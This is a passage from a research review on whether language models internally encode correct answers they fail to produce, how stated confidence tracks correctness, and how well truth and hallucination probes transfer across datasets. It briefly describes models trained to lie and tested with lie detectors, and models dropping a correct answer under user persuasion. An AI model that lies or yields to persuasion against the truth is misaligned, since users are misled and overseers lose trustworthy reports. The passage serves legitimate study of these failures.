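An earlier version of the paper contained a programming error and reached a different conclusion. The code normalised the final state twice, and the logits it reconstructed matched the model's own top choice as little as 16% of the time. In that version, strengthening the correct answer almost never worked for Qwen2.5-3B, and the researchers divided models into those that failed because the correct answer was too weak and those that failed because a rival answer was too strong. In the corrected version, the same edit repairs 90.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, and the researchers have withdrawn that division. The prompts and question sets also changed between versions, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

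Another experiment does not use the answer's output vector. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as "Question: … Answer:", but not in another, such as "Q: … A:". They then copied hidden states from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the model, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In the eight main models, copying the state from a successful prompt into a failing prompt about the same fact produced the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying from a successful prompt about a different fact worked in at most 12.0%. The copied state must therefore carry information about the particular fact and not just a general tendency to answer well. This doesn't show that the failing prompt's own state contained the answer, because the information came from the successful prompt. The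 search found only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model among 500 questions, so changing the format would fix few of the failures.

The best evidence that a failing model uses the decodable signal comes from removing it. In readable failures, Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction from the layer where the logit lens had found it most strongly. In the Qwen3 models, this lowered the final margin by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than removing a random direction did. The later layers had therefore been using the signal, but it was too weak to make the model output the correct token. The eight main models gave similar results, but Ruscio and Thompson treat these as provisional because their code may have matched some records incorrectly.

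### Why most full answers remain wrong

A correct first token often does not lead to a correct full answer. When Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the correct token and let the eight main models continue, the first token was right in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

The edit affects one step, and the model generates everything after that from its own hidden states. If the correct answer is "New Orleans", an edit that produces "New" may still lead to "New York". The researchers found that some of the repaired tokens also began another candidate answer, but they didn't establish how often the model then gave that other answer.

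Ruscio and Thompson also prevented the models from starting with punctuation or special symbols, which could have helped by itself. On the Qwen3 models, this restriction alone gave correct full answers in 1.5% to 5.0% of failures, compared with 20.7% to 37.1% with the edit, so it doesn't explain most of the repaired answers.

### Do later layers override correct answers?

If the correct answer ranks first in a middle layer but not at the output, the layers in between may have overridden it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found this in a special setting, where they gave models solved examples with consistently swapped labels before each question. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, for example, a prompt might mark every positive text as negative and every negative one as positive.

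They then used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and swapped examples. From a certain layer on, accuracy kept rising after correct examples but fell after swapped ones. In GPT-J, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the later layers caused the drop by switching off either the entire layers or only their attention heads. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

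| Model | Swapped labels: full model | Swapped: late layers off | Swapped: late heads off | Correct labels: full model | Correct: late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J, switching off the late layers raised accuracy by ten points when the examples in the prompt had swapped labels, and lowered it by only 1.5 points when the labels were correct. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect. Some of these heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped prompts by 38.9% on average. The improvement for GPT-NeoX is too small to distinguish from noise.

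This is causal evidence that late layers can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But following the examples in these prompts meant swapping the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that late layers also override facts when someone asks an ordinary question. Ruscio and Thompson's experiments suggest that late layers can also help. When they copied only the outputs of the late layers' non-attention components from a successful prompt, they recovered the correct token in 50% to 90% of cases.

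DoLa, a method for generating more factual text (Chuang and colleagues, 2024), relies on the later layers adding correct information. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how DoLa sets aside tokens that have low probability at the final layer, then subtracts an earlier layer's logits from the final layer's. Suppose the final layer gives London 40% and Leeds 30%, and the earlier layer gives them 30% and 3%. London's probability has grown by a third and that of Leeds tenfold, so DoLa chooses Leeds. After swapped labels, the later layers add wrong information, so the same subtraction would tend to make the answers worse.

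To study where a model's answers come from, Chen and colleagues applied Llama-2-chat-7B's output vectors to its hidden state in layer 26 of 32, at the end of the prompt's subject ("Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by"). The model's answer was among the 50 highest-scoring tokens 81% of the time when it was correct, but only 24% of the time when it was wrong.

This suggests that many wrong answers arise elsewhere in the computation, not from what the model has stored about the subject. However, Chen and colleagues tracked only the answers the model produced, so the figures don't show how often the model encoded a correct answer but failed to produce it.

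### Likely text and true text

A common explanation for lost answers starts with training, which rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the next token in its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 80 of 100 passages complete a sentence with a popular misconception and 20 with the truth, and nothing else in the passages tells them apart. Mathematically, the model then gets its best training score by giving the misconception a probability of 80%.

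The further claim is that the model also encodes which completion is true, but outputs a false one because it is more likely as text. Orgad and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason their models kept giving wrong answers that the probe rejected. None of the experiments here tests it directly. A direct test would change what a model is trained to predict and measure whether it then fails less often to produce the correct answers it encodes.

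The indirect evidence is mixed. Common words have a baseline advantage, as one would expect from training on likely text, but removing the frequency direction rescued few answers. The training objective also doesn't explain why the gap in K was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, since both models learned mainly by predicting text. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that differences in training data, methods or architecture are responsible.

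A model can also lose a correct answer without a conflict between truth and likelihood. If it has rarely seen a fact, it may encode the fact only weakly, so that the correct answer beats a few decoys in a middle layer but not the highest-scoring of tens of thousands of tokens at the output. Removing the correct token's direction lowered that token's final margin, which is consistent with either a weak signal that the later layers still use or a stronger one that they partly suppress.

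## Why stated confidence departs from correctness

Xi and colleagues had to fine-tune their models to make the models' stated confidence match a probe's estimate of correctness. Models without such training still compute their stated confidence from their hidden states, and researchers have begun to trace what information they use.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces this computation through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contains a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break. Next comes an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt ends with "Confidence:".

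The model could compute its confidence at that final colon, when it has to name a class, or it could do so earlier and store the result. The line break is a good place to look for a stored result because the hidden state there can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt.

To locate the signal, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones. They steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference at one position and one layer. Steering changed the reported confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token right after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token.

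Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the reported confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the original layer-25 state at the line break brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after the line break brought back none.

To test whether the line break stored the model's confidence in its answer or the answer's content, the researchers copied line-break states between unrelated questions. Copying a state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence the model reported, and copying in the other direction raised it. Both effects were larger than when the two questions had similar confidence.

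Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. The results suggest this sequence:

1. The line break gathers information from the answer. Blocking this step changed about 20% of the digits, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28.
2. The final colon reads the stored signal from the line break. Blocking this step changed about 21% of the digits, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36.
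3. The output vectors turn the colon's final state into a confidence rating.

Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer directly changed only about 10% of the digits, no more than a control did.

This can't be the only route, since most digits stayed the same whichever step the researchers blocked. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the signal can also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, also seems to have another route, since erasing its line-break state didn't disrupt the rating and its late reasoning tokens carried similar information.

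The stored signal is more than a summary of the answer's probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the line-break state explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer, but stated confidence was no better than the average log-probability at separating correct from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

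### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's stated confidence draws on the same internal signal that predicts its chance of being right. They measured the model's success rate on each question by sampling 50 answers. One linear probe predicted this rate from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another linear probe predicted the confidence the model stated when a different prompt asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem.

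In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in success rates on test questions (R² = 0.55), and the confidence probe reached an R² of 0.85. But the two probes learned almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but doesn't use this information when it states its confidence.

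They also compared these prompts with a joint prompt that asks for both a confidence rating and a solution. This time, they found the confidence direction by subtracting the average low-confidence hidden state from the average high-confidence one, and they found the accuracy direction the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

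Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" because they think solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its own chances. The name doesn't fit the order of events well, since the joint prompt has the model rate its confidence before solving the problem. The researchers read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either the rating or the solution. The written reasoning therefore can't have changed that state, though the instruction to solve the problem may have. The negative cosine also doesn't show that the model stated higher confidence on questions it got wrong. Testing that would require comparing the stated confidence ratings with the success rates.

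### Directions at right angles can give correlated scores

A low cosine is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems. If two probes have weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their scores over many questions is

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together. The cosine is the same formula without Σ. Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates, which vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads only the first coordinate and the other only the second, their cosine is 0 but their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

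Noise in training can also hide a shared signal. Suppose we train two probes for the same task on separate data, and each weight vector is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. In thousands of dimensions, the random parts are almost at right angles to each other and to the common part, so the cosine between the two weight vectors is about 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The probes can still give nearly identical scores if the hidden states hardly vary along the random parts.

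Miao and Ungar therefore ran tests that are more informative than the cosine. They found ten directions that help to predict accuracy and ten that help to predict confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R², while removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. They also looked for the combinations of accuracy and confidence directions whose scores correlated most strongly on test questions. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The directions for one quantity never explained more than 5.6% of the variation in the other.

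In this model, the two signals are largely separate but still correlated at 0.40, well above what a cosine below 0.04 might suggest.

### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar built a steering vector for each of three models to test whether the confidence direction affects what the model says. They asked the same questions with different notes attached, such as "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities", and compared the hidden states for high and low confidence ratings of the same question. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty, so the vector captures how confident the model sounds, whatever its real chance of success.

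The table shows results on competition mathematics. The first three columns of numbers give the average stated confidence, in percent, under the strongest downward steering, no steering, and the strongest upward steering. The last two give the ECE, in percentage points, before and after the researchers chose a steering strength for each question.

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up | ECE before | ECE after |
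|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The direction clearly affects the stated number, and vectors built from mathematics questions also worked on trivia and exam questions. But the effect was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the same range of steering moved Qwen's average only from 52.6 to 64.1.

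For each question, the researchers used the accuracy probe to predict the model's success rate, then applied the amount of steering that produces that level of confidence on average. This cut the ECE by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6.

The improvement shows that steering can make a model state a probe's estimate, as training did for Xi and colleagues. It doesn't show that the model has learned to use its own accuracy signal, because the probe supplies the estimate from outside. Anyone with the probe could report its recalibrated score without steering the model.

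When Miao and Ungar steered a model while it both solved the problem and rated its confidence, larger changes in confidence brought larger drops in accuracy. Two directions can thus be nearly at right angles without having independent effects, although a strong push in any direction might disrupt the model's work. They avoided the problem by asking for the rating in a separate run.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

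Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects how likely the model is to stick with its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

He tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, without letting them reason in writing. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate prompt. In a later prompt, he showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to choose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The confidence prompt didn't mention this later choice.

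Kumaran compared two forms of stated confidence, a verbal class and a number from 0 to 100, with the probability of the chosen option's token. He used AUROC to measure how well each signal predicted correctness and abstention. The last column gives the median difference between the two AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention minus AUROC for correctness |
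|---|---|---|
| Stated class | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

Token probabilities predicted correctness and abstention about equally well, while stated confidence predicted abstention much better than it predicted correctness. The figures for stated confidence leave out one combination where Gemma 4 answered "100" almost every time.

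Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the first and third are correct. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.7, the AUROC for abstention is 1, because confidence alone determines whether it abstains.

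Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated class that token probability could predict, and tested the remainder. It still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not reliably predict correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token probability that the stated class could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Both signals therefore carry their own information about abstention, and they differ most clearly in how well they track correctness.

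The results show that something unrelated to correctness influences both the model's stated confidence and its later decision. This may be "commitment", but it could also be a persistent mistake in how the model estimates its own correctness. If a familiar-sounding name makes the model overrate an answer, it will state high confidence and later stand by the answer, whether or not the answer is right. The two prompts show the same question and answer, so they would trigger the same mistake. Kumaran himself accepts that stated confidence can be a subjective estimate of correctness, even if it matches the truth poorly.

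Models that reason in writing showed a similar gap for stated confidence, with a median of 0.16 over 16 combinations of model and dataset. But their token probabilities no longer predicted correctness reliably, and stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. For Qwen 3 235B on hard exam questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.54 for token probability. A likely reason is that the model has settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the final token's probability reflects little of its earlier doubt.

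### What the hidden state adds about the decision

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state right after its answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The stated class, the stated number and the token probability together reached about 0.82 for abstention and about 0.66 for correctness. In this test, the hidden state therefore added a lot of information about what the model would do but hardly any about whether it was right. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3, where the probes scored 0.95 for abstention and 0.64 for correctness, and the combined outputs scored 0.65 and 0.59.

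The cosine between Gemma 4's decision and correctness probes was −0.01, which should be read with the same caution as Miao and Ungar's result. A high cosine can also mislead. In one layer of Gemma 3, the directions Kumaran derived for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine of about 0.80, but the two scores had a correlation of only 0.32 on the same questions. For Gemma 4, the cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48 and the correlation was 0.18.

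A steering test gives better evidence that the two signals have separate effects. Kumaran took Gemma 4's stated-confidence direction, removed the part it shared with the token-probability direction, and used the rest to steer the model as it chose whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. The part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3 because its two directions overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

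### How far the prompt changes the number

A stable estimate of correctness should give similar rankings however one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used three formats:

- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
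- a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a pass scores zero.

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat the formats as equivalent only if their rank correlation was at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice.

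Of the 15,000 confidence ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models' choices often contradicted these high ratings. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore never pass, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

This is a demanding test of consistency, because the choice also requires the model to weigh a penalty, and nearly all the ratings are above 90, which leaves little variation to correlate. The models were also small. In Kumaran's study, the stated class and the stated number agreed somewhat better on factual questions, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. On hard exam questions, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.46. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate the same trivia questions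 twice, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63. Ratings therefore vary considerably even when the format stays the same, and changing the format usually lowers agreement further.

The decision to abstain also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers to factual questions when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness under both prompts.

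A model's stated confidence can also change during a conversation without a matching change in accuracy. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), users asked a model to answer again, agreed with it, or argued for a right or wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved. P(True) hardly changed when the user merely asked again or agreed, but P(True) fell by 0.85 on average when the user persuaded the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

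Tran also trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to later turns. The probe's score rose when Qwen2.5-7B switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, as it should. But it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. In this model, the score seems to reflect both whether the answer is true and whether the model keeps it. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training set, but not for four other models.

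## Where the probe's advantage shrinks or disappears

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers trained and tested a probe on the same dataset. In practice, people checking a model's answers rarely have labels for exactly the kind of question that will come up, so a useful probe also has to work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested this with the ten datasets from their main comparison. For each dataset, they trained probes on each of the other datasets and tested them on the first dataset, using the token and layer that had worked best for it.

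Each probe's score was max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.30, counts as 0.70. This is reasonable for testing whether two datasets share a direction, but it overstates how well such a probe would work as a detector, because a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse its scores. And since no score can fall below 0.5, a score slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer.

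For Mistral-7b-instruct, the transferred probes' AUROCs were mostly above 0.5, but they rarely beat that of Orgad and colleagues' best logit method, which uses the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens. The scores above 0.5 are therefore weaker evidence of a general signal for truth than they appear.

The logit score needs no training, so it works on a new dataset whenever the model tends to give its wrong answers lower logits. On Mistral's mathematics answers, it reaches an AUROC of 0.71. A probe trained on another dataset that scored 0.70 there would be far better than guessing, but no better than the logit score. The simplest explanation is that the transferred probes mostly detect the model's uncertainty, which its outputs also reflect. Comparing AUROCs doesn't prove this, since two detectors with the same AUROC can be right about different answers.

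Probes still transferred to some extent between datasets that require similar skills. One group of datasets required recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles), and another common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and judging whether one sentence follows from another). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. They could not explain why transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other.

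Even between sets of factual questions, how well a probe transfers depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict from the end of the question whether the model would answer correctly, then applied them without retraining to two other question sets. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat a constant guess of the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the transferred probes did worse on average than the constant guess.

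### The dispute over a universal truth direction

Orgad and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with earlier work. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, separated true from false statements with simple linear probes and took this as evidence that models represent truth along a "truth direction".

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how consistent such directions are. The statements came from this earlier work and covered six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish translations. The researchers trained four simple kinds of probe on affirmative statements, then tested the probes on negated statements about the same facts.

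Negation helps to separate truth from familiarity. A probe that detects only whether words often occur together will give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Among negated statements, it will therefore rank false ones above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. Bao and colleagues required an AUROC above 0.5, so they would count this as a failure, but it would count as nearly perfect transfer under Orgad and colleagues' measure.

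The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-trained version. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". When the researchers gave this model random weights, the probes' AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes alone weren't creating the direction.

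These findings conflict less with those of Orgad and colleagues than they seem to. Beating 0.5 is much easier than beating the logit score. Negating or combining statements also leaves the underlying facts the same, whereas Orgad and colleagues moved probes between tasks as different as trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Bao and colleagues report that their probes also transferred to exam and trivia questions, which is consistent with the transfer Orgad and colleagues found between factual tasks.

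The false examples also come from different sources. Researchers wrote the false statements about cities and inventors, and a capable model might never produce most of them itself. The wrong answers in Orgad and colleagues' study all came from the models under test. If a direction represents what a model treats as true, it could separate the researchers' true statements from their false ones almost perfectly and still miss many of the model's own mistakes.

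Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised empirical and conceptual objections to truth probes. They tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways", including with negation. The model they tested was LLaMA 30b, according to a short version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

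Bao and colleagues reply that the models, not the probes, cause the failures, since the same simple probes that fail on Llama-2-7B succeed on the most capable model they tested. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test LLaMA 30b, and their evidence is a trend across a few models from one family.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue on conceptual grounds that these methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. One reason is that researchers can label only statements they know to be true or false, and most of the true ones are also widely believed. A probe that learned to detect "most people believe this" would do almost as well in training as one that learned to detect truth. The two probes would give different answers on popular misconceptions and on questions that nobody can answer yet, where a truth detector would be most useful.

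A probe that succeeds on negated statements may still be tracking common belief rather than truth, because negating a widely believed statement usually gives one that few people believe. A better test would use statements where truth and common belief differ. Training without labels doesn't solve the problem, since the probe may still learn something other than truth.

None of this implies that models lack beliefs. In the *Philosophical Studies* version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treat the question as empirical. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in existing methods and propose a probe with more than two classes. A two-class probe has to lean towards "true" or "false" even when the model has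 no information about a statement.

For detecting lies, a plain query can be hard to improve on. Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements, including lies it had trained them to tell, as truthful or not, and reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Its best technique, which reached 0.88, also used a query, but the model had extra training in honesty.

### Recognising hard questions

Even on its own dataset, a probe can score well by recognising hard questions, much as it might recognise topics, without judging individual answers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

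The agent attempted each of two programming tasks ten times. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, without looking at the attempts themselves. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
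- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same score, which counts as half right.
- In one pair, the failure is from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task it is 0.5, so the predictor does no better than chance at identifying which attempt at a task will fail.

In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

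AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(same task) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different tasks)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a w of 0.00068. Even a perfect ranking within every task would then add only 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC through the first term.

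On 80,036 attempts at programming tasks, a predictor that used only how often the same model failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.945 when all tasks were pooled, but 0.500, or chance, within tasks. The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of two other agents after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, these probes were also close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2.

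The probes easily identified which software project a task came from, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and predicted the length of the record so far with an R² of up to 0.98. For Laguna, length alone predicted failure better than the best probe in the pooled comparison, but its AUROC within tasks was only about 0.50. The experiment was large enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55, so it could have missed a weaker signal.

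An agent may have done little by its tenth turn that determines whether it will succeed, so predicting the outcome with these probes was harder than judging a finished answer. Still, predictors based on the visible record of an attempt improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, measured on the same set of attempts, all at least ten turns long. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Bulut (2026) also found that a hidden-state probe of written reasoning scored well when problems were pooled but near chance when comparing attempts at the same problem.

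### Comparing two answers to the same question

A probe can't use a question's difficulty as a cue when it has to choose between a right and a wrong answer to that same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used this test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. A linear probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin left out replies that had stated an answer by then.

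On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The token probabilities contained almost no information about how hard the puzzle was, so this gap of 0.243 may overstate the advantage of the hidden states.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps required. The baseline now reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline serves only as a control, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, and nobody would know that for a new question.

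The comparison within questions gave these results:

| Model and task | Pairs of answers | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Ouro-RLTT, school mathematics | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The first row shows that the probe detected more than difficulty. But a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, so the signal was also present in the visible text. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the reply than the right one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier and 52% of the others. The probe may have been detecting when the model was about to answer too soon. The other two rows are compatible with either chance or a modest signal.

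Some of the earlier results pass this test more clearly, including Gekhman and colleagues' scores for K and Liu and colleagues' comparison on SciQ. In both, the probe reads the hidden state after a complete candidate answer, so the state can reflect that particular answer.

A probe's pooled score on finished answers may still depend heavily on how hard the questions are. On trivia questions given to Mistral, Orgad and colleagues' probe came within 0.09 of its best score before the model began its answer.

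### What the question text already predicts

When each question has only one answer, researchers can at least compare the probe with predictors that use only the question. Kazei did this with 784 questions in three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. His four baselines used word frequencies, other features of the text, the question's subject, and its group, a rough label for difficulty.

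For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on those about earlier facts. On the obscure facts, it was 2.5 points less accurate. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between splits of the data, so none of these differences is clear evidence of a gain. Kazei also chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe.

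The same probe did much better at predicting whether Qwen would refuse a question or give a wrong answer, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points. The model's hidden state just before it starts to reply largely determines whether it refuses, while the correctness of its answer also depends on facts about the world.

The small gain doesn't hold for every model. On balanced samples from two other sets of factual questions, the gains over the best text baseline were:

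| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Part of Llama's gain came from predicting refusals, which counted as incorrect, but 20.8 and 17.7 points remained after Kazei removed the refusals. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects it comes from a step in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered confidently and wrongly. He hasn't tested this, and he notes that a better text classifier might reduce all these gains.

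### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some benchmarks let a detector succeed without assessing truth. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Its control, TXTEMB, compares the word frequencies of the two answers without using hidden states.

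The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B on four of the datasets. The first two contain ready-made answers, and the last two answers a model generated freely. The single-layer probe is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's method. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT is a linear probe on the differences between hidden states in four layers.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
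|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Single-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

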